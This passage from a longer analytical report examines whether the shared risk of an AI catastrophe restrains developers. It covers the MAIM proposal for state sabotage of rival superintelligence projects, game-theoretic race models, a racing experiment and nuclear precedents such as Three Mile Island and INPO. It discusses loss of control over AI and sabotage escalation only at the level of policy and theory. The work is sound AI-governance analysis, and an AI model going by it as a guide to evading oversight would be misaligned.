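If the danger from their own systems doesn't restrain developers enough, the threat of retaliation by a rival could. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call their proposal for such a threat Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a name deliberately modeled on mutual assured destruction (MAD). A state that made an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence would expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeded. The rivals could start with covert sabotage, move to open cyberattacks and finally bomb the data centers.

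Rivals would have two motives to attack an AI project. If it succeeded, its owner might dominate them, and if its owner lost control of the system, they might die along with everyone else. Unlike the danger of misalignment, the threat of attack can deter leaders who think their own system is perfectly safe, because they only have to believe that a rival will attack it.

For the scheme to work, states would have to tell one another which projects they consider intolerable and how they would escalate. They would need to see enough of a rival's work to act in time, perhaps through inspections. They would also have to leave their own projects open to attack, since burying a data center or securing it very heavily could look like preparation for a bid for dominance. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) adds that there must be some level of progress that outsiders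 can detect and interrupt early enough to prevent superintelligence.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, AI policy researchers Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that these conditions hold. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps, none of which clearly calls for an attack. They add that sabotage may fail because engineers can rebuild data centers or move training elsewhere. Governments currently regard training AI as normal business and missile strikes on data centers as outrageous, and MAIM requires them to take nearly the opposite view.

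They also think fear of escalation could deter the saboteur. In 2018 the United States said it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer some risk of American domination to some risk of nuclear war, and American leaders, knowing this, might treat a threat of sabotage as a bluff.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that critics are judging MAIM by the wrong standard. MAD relies on retaliation, while MAIM relies on preemption, which they compare to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. A saboteur does not need forces that can survive a first strike, and the threat can work even if nobody can prove who was responsible. They also say states could draw a line at the point where a large fleet of AI systems designs the next generation without human researchers. They expect this stage to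 last months or years, long enough for a rival to act.

The reply on attribution and second strikes is convincing, but if MAIM is preemption, eighty years without nuclear war are poor evidence that it would work. The history of attacks on other countries' weapons programs is the closer precedent.

Hendrycks and Khoja are less convincing on vague red lines. They argue that threats can work without exact limits, and cite the American warning of nuclear retaliation for a destructive cyberattack, which no rival seems eager to test. But Wildeford and Delaney use much the same warning to explain why China might not dare to sabotage an American project, so evidence that the warning deters rivals also supports their argument.

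Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND noted that a state loses its AI project whether it halts the project itself or a rival wrecks it, so being sabotaged is little worse than holding back. A nuclear attacker, by contrast, gets a payoff of −2 by attacking and 0 by doing nothing. A state that races toward superintelligence and is sabotaged ends up without superintelligence, just as it would if it hadn't raced, so it may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a determined state would still have to spend heavily on protecting its project, and would face rising pressure and reveal its intentions to everyone. They consider MAIM useful if it slows such a state down, even if it doesn't stop it. That is reasonable, but it is a much weaker claim than the one people usually make for MAD.

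Vulnerability may be the hardest condition to maintain. A state that fears sabotage has reason to protect its data centers, as it does against thieves and terrorists. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race is dangerous with or without their scheme, because states would consider sabotage anyway, and that rules and inspections would at least make the danger more predictable. That may be the best argument for MAIM, but it is an argument for managing a conflict and gives little reason to expect restraint without one.

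MAIM is also a proposal about states. Companies have no missiles, and attacking a competitor's data center would be a serious crime, so two American developers cannot deter each other in this way, even if each believes that the other's next system might kill everyone. A foreign government might threaten them both, but under this proposal it would act against a bid for dominance and would have no obvious reason to interfere with an ordinary product that its developer had tested too little. The closest a company can come to punishing a competitor that breaks a pause is to resume racing, which would also raise the risk to itself.

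## Whether a larger shared catastrophe makes rivals more careful

In the previous section's two-player race to superintelligence, a worse shared catastrophe made restraint easier because it lowered the risk threshold above which holding back was the better choice. Other models of nearly the same race give the opposite result, mostly because their assumptions differ about what a rival does when one developer waits.

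### When the catastrophe cancels out

The "suicide region" in the Lowy Institute article is also the central idea of a formal model. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, has two rivals deciding when to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the cognitive work people do. Whoever deploys first is the leader, and the other becomes the follower. Deployment costs *I*. With probability π the system works as intended and is worth *V*, of which the follower receives a share *S*. Otherwise it causes a catastrophe that costs each of them *D*. Their expected payoffs are:

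- Leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- Follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

A rival is willing to deploy as soon as leading is worth as much as following. When the two payoffs are set equal, the term (1 − π)*D* appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

*V* = *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)π).

Suppose deployment costs 10, a catastrophe causes a loss of 400, the chance of success is 80% and the winner takes everything. Leading then beats following once the system is worth more than 12.5. But leading has a positive expected payoff only above 112.5, because the leader also faces an expected loss of 80 from catastrophe. At a value of 50, leading is worth −50 and following is worth −80, so each rival rushes to deploy even though it expects to end up worse off. The suicide region is the range between 12.5 and 112.5. If the loss from catastrophe doubles to 800, the upper limit rises to 212.5 but the lower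 limit stays at 12.5, so the region grows and neither rival has a reason to wait longer.

The algebra is right, but like the Lowy Institute article, it assumes that the rival will go ahead regardless. A developer that doesn't deploy becomes the follower, and its rival deploys at the same moment with the same 20% chance of catastrophe. Tan defends this assumption by saying that the race is already under way and that the opponent's acceleration is the default. Under this assumption, waiting never makes anyone safer. But in the same model, safety research raises the chance of success over time. If both rivals waited until that chance reached 90%, each one's expected loss from catastrophe would fall from 80 to 40. The comparison leaves out this benefit because it covers only leading and following at a single moment.

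Tan's comparison with nuclear weapons shows why this assumption matters. In a stable standoff, a state that doesn't strike gets roughly zero, because nobody else strikes either. Setting the attacker's payoff to zero gives a threshold of (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π, where π is now the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy. With the numbers above, the threshold is 112.5, and it rises with *D*. In this model, a larger disaster deters nuclear states because a state that waits survives. The formula is the same whether an enemy's weapon or the state's own does the damage. AI developers would face the same threshold if they could wait without a rival deploying.

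If a developer trusts its own system more than its rival's, the size of the catastrophe can affect its decision again, but a larger catastrophe makes it more eager to go first. Suppose it puts its own chance of success at 80% and its rival's at 70%. Letting the rival go first would add ten percentage points to the risk, an expected loss of 40. That exceeds the cost of deployment, so the developer would want to go first even if its system were worth nothing. Tan calls this added incentive the "saviour premium", and it grows with *D*.

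Tan proposes two remedies. Under the first, developers would post money before deployment and forfeit it if they skipped an independent safety certification. The follower doesn't pay this penalty, so it doesn't cancel out. For the leader to account for the harm to both sides, the penalty would have to be 2*D*, which Tan concedes is impossible when *D* is the harm from global ruin. The second remedy is to share the prize. In the example, the follower would need about 47% of it, and with an equal split nobody would gain by deploying first.

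Tan also predicts that a limited AI disaster would not slow the race unless it led governments to change these payoffs. That prediction follows from the cancellation, so it depends on the assumption that a rival will deploy regardless.

### When a rival may also hold back

Abraham, Kavner and Moon reach a different conclusion in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. As Tan describes their model, two players choose whether to cooperate before the race begins, and mutual restraint becomes stable when the expected harm from misalignment exceeds the first-mover advantage. As in the previous section's race, a player deciding whether to race against a restrained rival has to weigh the full harm of the catastrophe, because it would not happen if neither side raced.

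Mutual racing may be stable too, which makes this another Stag Hunt. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) similarly describes the race to superintelligence as a "trust dilemma". *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also found that adding cumulative existential risk to a race model could create conditions for cooperation.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) calculated how bad the catastrophe would have to be to make rivals more careful in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. In their model, two states each choose to pause or race. A state that races has a better chance of winning, but a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins. A state that pauses takes full precautions and causes no catastrophe if it wins. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − *W*. If there is one, each state loses *C*. The winner's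 advantage, *W*, is 1 if the winner takes everything and 0 if both states do equally well. Technological uncertainty, σ, makes the outcome of the race harder to predict.

For two states with equal capabilities, their formulas give these thresholds:

| *W* | σ | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | *C* above 1.6 | *C* above 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | *C* above 0.8 | *C* above 2.2 |
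| 0.7 | 0.1 | *C* above 0.8 | *C* above 5.9 |

In the top row, both states race if a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. From 1.6 to 8.9, each does whatever it expects the other to do. Above 8.9, both pause. A smaller prize or greater uncertainty lowers both thresholds.

The catastrophe matters here even when the rival races, because a state that pauses might still win and would then deploy a safe system. This is a generous picture of a moratorium, because one state still ends up with safe superintelligence when both pause. A real ban might leave both without it for decades. The parameter σ measures how much luck decides the winner, and the more luck matters, the less a state gains by cutting corners. Roussel and colleagues also interpret σ as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but their formulas don't fit that interpretation because one state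 always wins.

When capabilities are unequal, a larger shared catastrophe can restrain the frontrunner without restraining the laggard. Suppose one state has an 88% chance of winning when both make the same choice, with *W* at 1 and σ at 0.1. If the loss from the catastrophe is between 1.4 and 3.6, the frontrunner pauses whatever its rival does, while the laggard races to catch up. Only a still larger loss restrains the laggard too.

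The moratorium model is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. Neither fact affects the algebra, but the thresholds depend on the 15% risk, which is the authors' own estimate based on surveys of researchers.

### Developers that can change speed

If each side chooses only once between racing and pausing, neither can respond to the other's choice. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each set their speed anywhere from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing) and change it at any time. A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or institutional preparedness, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1.

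There is no risk until the more capable firm's capability exceeds the threshold. Both firms then face a common hazard, which can increase as the gap between capability and safety widens. Pausing doesn't end the hazard at once, because the existing system remains dangerous until safety catches up. A catastrophe permanently ends both firms' profits, which is the only harm they care about.

At full speed, a firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α and its rival's progress lowers them at the smaller rate β, so each firm's profits grow at α − β if both race. If both pace, they keep level with the safety threshold, and profits grow at *g*(α − β) with no risk. Joint racing therefore adds (1 − *g*)(α − β) to profit growth, and joint pacing is at least as good if the hazard is at least that large. For example, if *g* = 0.5 and α − β = 0.1 a year, racing raises profit growth from 5% to 10%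 a year, and a 5% annual hazard exactly offsets the gain.

The hazard may rise during a race, so Fudenberg and Koh use an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make joint racing from the safety boundary worth the same amount. The 0.05 test applies to this figure and identifies which joint policy is better for the firms, but a firm might still prefer to race while its rival paces. What each firm will do depends on the equilibria, the pairs of strategies in which neither firm gains by changing its strategy alone.

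The paper has two equilibrium cutoffs. The lower one is (1 − *g*)(α − β), the same as the payoff test, and the upper one is (1 − *g*)α. If α is 0.3 and β is 0.2, the cutoffs are 5% and 15% a year. The table also assumes a discount rate of 20% a year and a constant hazard above the safety threshold. Its values are in years of current profit.

| Annual hazard | Joint racing | Joint pacing | What is an equilibrium |
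|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8.3 | 6.7 | Racing |
| 6% | 6.3 | 6.7 | Racing or pacing |
| 10% | 5.0 | 6.7 | Racing or pacing |
| 16% | 3.8 | 6.7 | Pacing |

The last column compares only these two patterns of behavior, and others may exist. Below the lower cutoff, pacing can't last. A firm that starts racing from a tie is never behind, so it faces the same hazard as it would if both firms raced, and it earns at least as much. So if joint racing is worth more than pacing, either firm would start racing.

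Above the upper cutoff, a firm with a lead would slow down for a while even if its rival never did. Keeping to the safety threshold loses it 15 percentage points of profit growth, since its rival's progress hurts it either way, but avoids a hazard above 15% until the rival catches up. Always racing is therefore not its best strategy.

Between the cutoffs, the outcome depends on what each firm expects its rival to do. In one of the paper's examples, which uses different numbers, a firm at the safety boundary has a small lead. Racing on is worth 0.345 per unit of its initial profits. Slowing down until its rival draws level is worse if both then race (0.340) but better if both then pace (about 0.370 by the same formulas).

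A larger hazard makes these firms more careful, but only once the danger is already high. When the chance of catastrophe is just under 5% a year, or about 39% over a decade of racing, the firms would still rather race together than pace. Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the harm to society. Faster safety progress and greater patience also make pacing easier to sustain.

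If competition is fiercer, with β at 0.29 instead of 0.2, a rival's progress cancels almost all the benefit of a firm's own, so firms gain very little when they all race. The lower cutoff then falls from 5% to 0.5%, which makes pacing possible at much lower hazards. The upper cutoff stays at 15%, so racing remains an equilibrium over the same range of hazards as before.

If capabilities are already far above the safety threshold, firms that would otherwise have advanced only as fast as safety allowed keep racing. Pausing would mean giving up years of growth while remaining exposed to the hazard until safety caught up. Agreement is therefore easier before capabilities have far outpaced safety research.

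### Resumed racing as punishment

Fudenberg and Koh show that the threat to resume racing can be enough to sustain pacing. Under this strategy, which economists call a grim trigger, both firms pace until either one stops, after which both race forever.

If the hazard never exceeds (1 − *g*)α, racing is the best response to a rival that races, so the threat to race is credible even though carrying it out raises the hazard for the firm that makes it. Permanent pacing is then an equilibrium exactly when it is worth at least as much as joint racing. In the table, a firm that breaks a pause at a 10% hazard gives up a future worth 6.7 for one worth 5.0.

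This punishment works because of the common hazard. If that hazard is only 2%, a threat to resume racing deters nobody, because both firms would rather race anyway. Unlike a state that retaliates with nuclear weapons, the injured firm adds no new harm and only withdraws its own restraint.

However, sustained cooperation is not necessarily safe. Fudenberg and Koh find equilibria in which firms that care enough about the future take turns at risky development, and both earn more than they would by pacing. Two companies could keep to such an agreement and still endanger everyone else.

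The threat also depends on each firm seeing what the other is doing. If a firm's new capabilities stay hidden until it deploys them, it can race secretly and build a lead equal to (1 − *g*) times the delay before its rival notices. It keeps that lead even if the rival then races too. With the numbers in the table, pacing fails at a 2% hazard however short the delay is. It holds for delays of up to about eight months at 6%, up to about four years at 10%, and any length at 16%.

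In this version, both firms may still race at any level of hazard, provided capabilities stay hidden for some time. If a firm is level with a rival that is racing, it can't reduce the danger by slowing down alone, because the rival's system determines the level of risk. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the time capabilities stay hidden.

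### When stopping is permanent

Two months earlier, the same economists, Fudenberg and Koh, had studied permanent stopping in *Racing to Ruin* (2026). In their model, two firms develop at full speed until they stop, and a firm that has stopped can never restart. The hazard comes from pushing the technology further, so it disappears once both firms have stopped, and they keep the profits from what they have already built.

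Suppose that racing raises a firm's profits at 50% a year for any given level of its rival's technology, while the hazard starts at 10% a year and grows at a rate of 40%. The hazard reaches 50% a year after about 4.0 years, and from then on a firm does better to stop if its rival does too. If the hazard is twice as high throughout, it reaches 50% after about 2.3 years. Greater danger therefore ends the race earlier in this example, which is the reverse of the result in Tan's model.

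If each firm sees at once when its rival stops, it stops too, because it gains nothing by continuing alone. Knowing this, either firm can safely stop first. It doesn't need to make threats, since self-interest is enough to make its rival stop, and it doesn't have to worry that the rival will restart later.

If news of a stop arrives late, racing until catastrophe can also become an equilibrium, but in the paper's numerical example the news would have to take, on average, 15 times as long to arrive as the catastrophe. Distrust is a bigger obstacle. Each firm may suspect that the other is irrational and will never stop. In the same example, with news taking on average twice as long as the catastrophe, every equilibrium ends in disaster if each firm puts the chance that its rival is rational below about 9%.

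The required trust seems low because the hazard in the example is extreme. If the hazard were 40% lower, the same formulas would put the required trust at about 38%. So firms need less trust to stop when the danger is greater. Faster news doesn't always help, though. At intermediate levels of trust, it can tempt each firm to keep racing until it sees proof that the other has stopped, which prevents both from stopping together.

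These results change if a dangerous technology carries a permanent risk even after everyone stops developing it. A firm then stops when its profit growth is at most λ′/(*r* + λ), where λ is the current hazard, λ′ is the rate at which further development increases it, and *r* is the discount rate. With a hazard of 5%, an increase of two percentage points a year and a discount rate of 5%, this limit is 20%, so a firm whose profits would grow at 15% stops. A further ten percentage points of permanent hazard lowers the limit to 10%, and the same firm carries on. Fudenberg and Koh call this a "nothing left to lose" effect, because the firm has less of a future to protect.

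So greater danger encourages restraint only if restraint can still remove the danger. In the September model, the hazard also continues during a pause, but it ends once safety catches up, so firms near the safety threshold still have a reason to wait.

### What one developer's restraint can change

Much of the disagreement between these models is about how much holding back reduces the chance of catastrophe. Suppose joint racing carries a 20% risk, and a developer gives up a benefit worth 1 by holding back. If its rival responds by holding back too with probability *f*, and joint restraint removes the risk, the developer's restraint lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.2*f*. If the catastrophe would mean a loss of 10, restraint is worthwhile when *f* is above 50%. If the loss would be 100, it is worthwhile when *f* is above 5%. If *f* is zero, restraint is not worthwhile however large the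 loss, which is the case Tan describes.

A larger shared catastrophe should therefore make developers more careful when there is some chance that restraint will be reciprocated. That chance depends partly on what developers expect of each other. If each is convinced that the other will race, both will race, and neither will learn that the other would have stopped.

A rival is more likely to reciprocate a pause that it can see, since it can't respond to one it doesn't know about or doesn't believe is real. The larger the prize for deploying first, the more a developer gives up by waiting. If the first to deploy would gain permanent control over everyone else, even a fairly good chance that a rival would reciprocate may not be enough to persuade a developer to wait.

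Whether reversibility helps depends on which step can be reversed. A permanent stop reassures a rival, while a reversible one lets the side that stopped punish a rival that cheats. Permanent deployment is the dangerous case because it leaves the other side no time to respond. Tan's assumptions best fit that final deployment. Fudenberg and Koh's September model better fits a period in which companies release one system after another and can still slow down.

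Tan partly accepts this distinction. If monitoring shows that a rival is far from being able to deploy, the leader can wait until the benefits justify the risk. As the rival gets close, the leader again faces pressure to deploy, and a laggard that sees the leader about to succeed may rush out an unsafe system. On this view, the prospect of catastrophe restrains developers for much of the race but not near the end, when a mistake would do the most harm.

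Step 4 of the hopeful argument, that AI developers will hold back because a catastrophe would harm them too, therefore also requires developers to believe that their rivals are reasonably likely to hold back if they do. A nuclear state in a quiet period can usually assume this, because its rival also survives by doing nothing. But if an AI developer holds back, its rival may still go ahead and expose both of them to the risk.

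## Catastrophe by accident and catastrophe by choice

Deterrence by punishment works by influencing decisions, such as whether to attack. It can't prevent a faulty switch or a misaligned AI system, because nobody decides to have one. A government that promised to punish any developer that caused an AI catastrophe would be threatening developers over an outcome they already want to avoid.

The difference between nuclear catastrophe by choice and AI catastrophe by accident is real, but smaller than it first looks. A nuclear war could also begin with an accident, and AI accidents depend on earlier decisions about testing, security and speed, which threats and self-interest can both influence.

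### Nuclear war by accident

The economist Schelling (1980) made accidental war part of deterrence theory in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. He asked how a state could credibly threaten a war that would ruin the state itself. An enemy may doubt that a government would deliberately start such a war over Berlin, but it may well believe that a crisis could slip out of the government's control. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance". He compared the brink of war to a curved slope that grows steeper toward the bottom, on which two people roped together may both fall even if neither jumps.

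Schelling's purest example is a box with a roulette wheel inside. The wheel spins once a day, one result sets off total war, and the government that started the box can't stop it until the enemy gives in. Schelling also considers a risk of 1% a week. At that rate, the chance of war would be about 4% over a month and about 41% over a year. He added that getting through such a crisis doesn't prove it was safe, just as surviving one round of Russian roulette doesn't prove that the game is safe.

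The government that makes the threat is also exposed to the risk. If winning the dispute is worth 1 and war would be a loss of *Y*, then in Schelling's algebra the threat is worthwhile only while the chance of an accidental war stays below 1/(1 + *Y*). The same threshold applies in the two-player race to superintelligence, for a developer whose rival holds back. In both cases, the shared downside limits the accident risk that a rational actor will accept but doesn't reduce it to zero.

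In Schelling's account, a government raises the risk of nuclear war to frighten its enemy, who can end the danger by giving way. An AI developer raises the risk of catastrophe as a side effect of building something it wants, and no concession from a rival would make its system safer.

Some nuclear dangers served no purpose. Early on November 9, 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defense command, showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Missile crews received a preliminary warning, and fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, though the president was not aboard. Within about six minutes, officers had checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles. Data from a training exercise had got into the live warning system. NORAD then built a separate site for such tests, but the following June a faulty computer chip produced new false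 warnings.

In January 1961 a B-52 bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs broke up in the air near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and three of its eight crew died. Each bomb was more than 200 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. One came down by parachute and went through most of the steps that lead to an explosion. Parker Jones, a safety supervisor at the Sandia weapons laboratory, wrote in 1969 that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe.

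Scott Sagan, Waltz's critic, studied many such cases in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). The sociologist Charles Perrow had argued that serious accidents are bound to happen in systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways and leave little time to correct mistakes. A more hopeful school held that well-run organizations could make dangerous technologies almost safe. Sagan found that the American nuclear record fitted Perrow's view better, partly because the armed services had reasons to play down near misses instead of learning from them.

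He also found that backups could add dangers. The US Air Force kept a nuclear-armed bomber circling near its radar base at Thule, Greenland, to confirm whether an attack had destroyed the base. In 1968 one of these bombers crashed a few miles away. If it had hit the base and a bomb had exploded, the evidence would have looked much like an attack.

All this happened to states that feared nuclear war. Fear of retaliation discouraged their leaders from attacking, but fear of a surprise attack made them keep bombers in the air and missiles ready to launch within minutes. They reduced the risk of deliberate war partly by accepting a higher risk of accidental war. No nuclear weapon has exploded by accident with its full force, but that is because of switches, procedures, officers who checked the radar, and some luck, not the threat of retaliation.

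### The accident risk that developers choose

An AI developer chooses how long to test its system, how much access to give it, and whether to release it when the test results are unclear, but can't choose whether the system turns out to be misaligned.

Suppose a catastrophe would wipe out a company worth $1 trillion, and another month of testing would cost the company $1 billion. If its owners count only money, the month is worth it when it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.1 percentage points. For someone who also counts eight billion lives, at a modest $1 million each, the month is worth it when it lowers the chance by more than about one in eight million. The people who run the company also want to stay alive, which narrows the gap between these two thresholds but doesn't close it.

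Deterrence can help prevent AI accidents indirectly, because developers choose whether to test their systems. A government can fine a developer for skipping a test or releasing a system without approval, though threatening to punish one for bad luck would serve no purpose.

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied how people choose accident risk when they are racing someone. Participants recruited online played companies in pairs. In each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them a step and a half and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who went furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

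The winner of a race could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in it. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by the group's maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. For example, a winner in the 60% group who had played Unsafe in half the rounds would face a 30% risk.

The payoff columns below apply these rules to players who make the same choice in every round of a race of nine rounds, the expected length. The last column gives the average share of Unsafe choices people actually made from the second round on.

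| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Only one Unsafe (Unsafe player, Safe player) | Both Unsafe | Unsafe choices made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109, 5 | 61 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 59 | 49, 5 | 27 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 59 | 12, 5 | 7 | 56.4% |

In the two riskier groups, a pair that always played Safe would have done far better than a pair that always played Unsafe, but people still chose Unsafe more than half the time. This is partly because the rules give a large reward for a small shortcut. A player who chooses Unsafe once in nine rounds beats a rival who always plays Safe. Even in the 90% group, that one move carries only a 10% risk of a setback, so the expected payoff is about 99. AI developers may face much the same temptation if each shortcut adds little danger and a narrow lead is worth a lot.

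Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play Safe more often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%. They found no difference. A separate test of each person's appetite for risk didn't predict how that person would play either. The 10% group chose Unsafe more often, but the researchers added that group later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% and 43% in the other two groups. Regressions on 2,888 decisions by 338 people, controlling for nationality and other characteristics, showed no statistically significant differences between the groups.

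After these planned tests failed, the researchers looked for other patterns, so the behavioral findings are exploratory. Most clearly, people were more likely to play Unsafe after their rival had just done so. In the main regressions, a rival's Unsafe move was associated with roughly double the odds of an Unsafe reply. The researchers had specified in advance a type of model that accounts for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. In that model, the odds rose by only about a third, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057).

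The evidence for the claim in the title is weaker. When both sides had just played Safe, players who were behind were more likely to choose Unsafe, but this was significant in only one of the two versions of the full regression (p = 0.048 and p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, however, those who were ahead tended to be slightly more likely to choose it again.

A setback in this experiment also hurt only the player who suffered it, so a reckless rival could take the prize but could not ruin both companies. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether a shared catastrophe makes people careful. It gives some reason to doubt that making accidents worse for the competitor who has them will make competitors much safer, though people playing for a couple of pounds may behave differently from people who think their lives are at stake.

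### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

If the first atomic bomb had ignited the atmosphere, it would have killed its makers along with everyone else. Wiescher and Langanke (2024) trace this fear to a 1942 meeting in Berkeley, where the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the heat of a fission bomb might set off a chain of fusion reactions in the air. According to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he raised his concern with colleagues including Hans Bethe, who headed the bomb project's theoretical division.

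Robert Oppenheimer, soon to direct the Los Alamos laboratory, traveled to tell his superior, Arthur Compton, that an atomic bomb might end humanity. According to the magazine Nautilus, Compton drove him to a lake so that they could talk in secret. The two men kept working because they feared a German bomb. But Compton later told the writer Pearl Buck that it would have been better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. In his memoir, he recalled agreeing with Oppenheimer that nobody should build the bomb unless the calculations firmly ruled this out.

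The calculation compared how fast fusion would heat the air with how fast radiation would cool it. If the air became hot enough, nitrogen nuclei would fuse and release energy, which might heat the neighboring air and spread the reaction. But hot electrons also radiate energy, and air is too transparent to trap it. The reaction can spread only if the heating is faster than the cooling.

In a 1946 report, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller concluded that energy losses would exceed gains at any temperature. Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?* quotes the one figure that worried them, a "safety factor" that falls to about 1.6 as the air gets hotter. This factor is the ratio of losses to gains, not the probability that life on Earth would survive. The 1.6 figure applies at around a hundred billion degrees and assumes that nitrogen nuclei fuse about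 as readily as their size would allow.

No bomb of the time could have heated enough air to anywhere near that temperature. According to the report, heating a large enough ball of air would take all the energy from about 1.5 million kilograms of fissile material, while the first test bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium. A passage from the report quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* adds that a sufficiently powerful bomb would need a volume of more than 1,000 cubic meters, and that even then another form of energy loss would increase the margin of safety.

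Bethe made a separate, less detailed argument in a 1946 essay, reissued as Bethe (2020). He pointed out that the air around an exploding bomb is much cooler than the center of an ordinary star, so nuclear reactions would be less frequent in that air than in stars, which burn slowly for billions of years.

The check was good, though not perfect. The 1946 report came out a year after the first test, and the wartime reasoning may have differed in its details. The report ended by calling for more work because the argument was complicated and lacked experimental support. The mathematician Richard Hamming remembered checking the arithmetic for a colleague at Los Alamos, then telling him that he couldn't vouch for the physical formulas. In 1954 the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test released about two and a half times the energy its designers had calculated, because they had overlooked a reaction in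 one of the bomb's ingredients.

Compton's limit of three in a million may not reflect any calculation. Kent (2000), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found it hard to see how anyone could have calculated such a figure, since the 1946 report argues from physical principles and gives no probability. The number comes from Buck's published interview, which Compton apparently never corrected. It is therefore weak evidence of how much risk the project would have accepted.

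A small group of scientists and the officials above them made the decision in secret during a war. Daniel Ellsberg, in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017), found no evidence that they had raised the question with the country's civilian leaders. The rest of the world, which would have shared the loss, had no say.

This episode supports part of Shah's case for careful developers. People in a race against a feared enemy stopped to ask whether their invention would kill everyone, and at least one of their leaders considered that outcome worse than defeat. But they concluded that it wouldn't happen, so they never had to give anything up. Well-understood physics also let them answer the question before the test, and the answer held for every later bomb of the same kind. AI developers have no comparable theory for determining in advance whether a new system is misaligned, and they have to ask again with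 each one.

### Reactor operators after Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half of the reactor core melted. Little radiation escaped. A similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio 18 months earlier, and operators there had at first made the same mistake, but nobody had warned the operators in Pennsylvania.

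Other electricity companies saw that an accident at one badly run plant could turn the public and the government against all of them. Before the end of the year they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every American company with a nuclear plant joined. The title of Joseph Rees's 1994 history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, describes their position well. Their shared downside led them to take collective precautions, so INPO is a better precedent for AI safety than anything in the nuclear standoff.

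INPO sent teams of inspectors, including staff from other companies, to spend about two weeks at each plant every year or two. They graded the plant and gave the results privately to its chief executive. At an annual meeting, the chief executives saw how their plants compared with the others. Rees thought the embarrassment of a low grade was one of INPO's most effective tools. INPO also collected fault reports from every plant, told the other plants what to look for, and accredited training programs.

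In 1980 a typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year, and by the late 1990s it had fewer than one. It is hard to say how much of this improvement was due to INPO. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, imposed many new requirements after the accident, and the companies also earned more when their reactors ran without interruption. All the companies joined INPO, so there is no outside group to compare them with. INPO could also miss serious problems. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten a hole almost all the way through the lid of the reactor vessel, damage that neither INPO nor the regulator had noticed for years.

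INPO had no power to close a plant, and peer pressure didn't always work. It criticized the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. In 1987 the regulator shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then wrote a harsh letter to the owner's board, and the company's top executives left. Rees concluded that INPO's influence depended on the regulator behind it, since a chief executive who ignored a bad grade from INPO could expect harsher treatment from the government.

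Insurance added to the pressure. The companies' mutual insurer required members to belong to INPO and considered INPO's grades when setting premiums. Federal law also makes the owners of all reactors contribute if an accident at any one of them causes very large claims, so each company could have to pay part of the losses from another's carelessness.

A common interest in avoiding accidents can lead companies to inspect one another and share what they learn, at least when a regulator and insurers support the effort. Nuclear power companies began doing this only after a reactor meltdown, which did little physical harm outside the plant. AI developers might respond in the same way to a limited accident that damaged the whole industry's reputation, but if the first serious accident were a catastrophe, that response would come too late.

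The power companies also had an easier task than AI developers would. In 1979 most of them were local monopolies that sold electricity at regulated prices, so a company lost no customers by helping another run its reactor safely. AI developers compete for the same customers, and a developer that explains in detail what went wrong with a new system may show a rival how to build a better one.

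## How easily new actors enter

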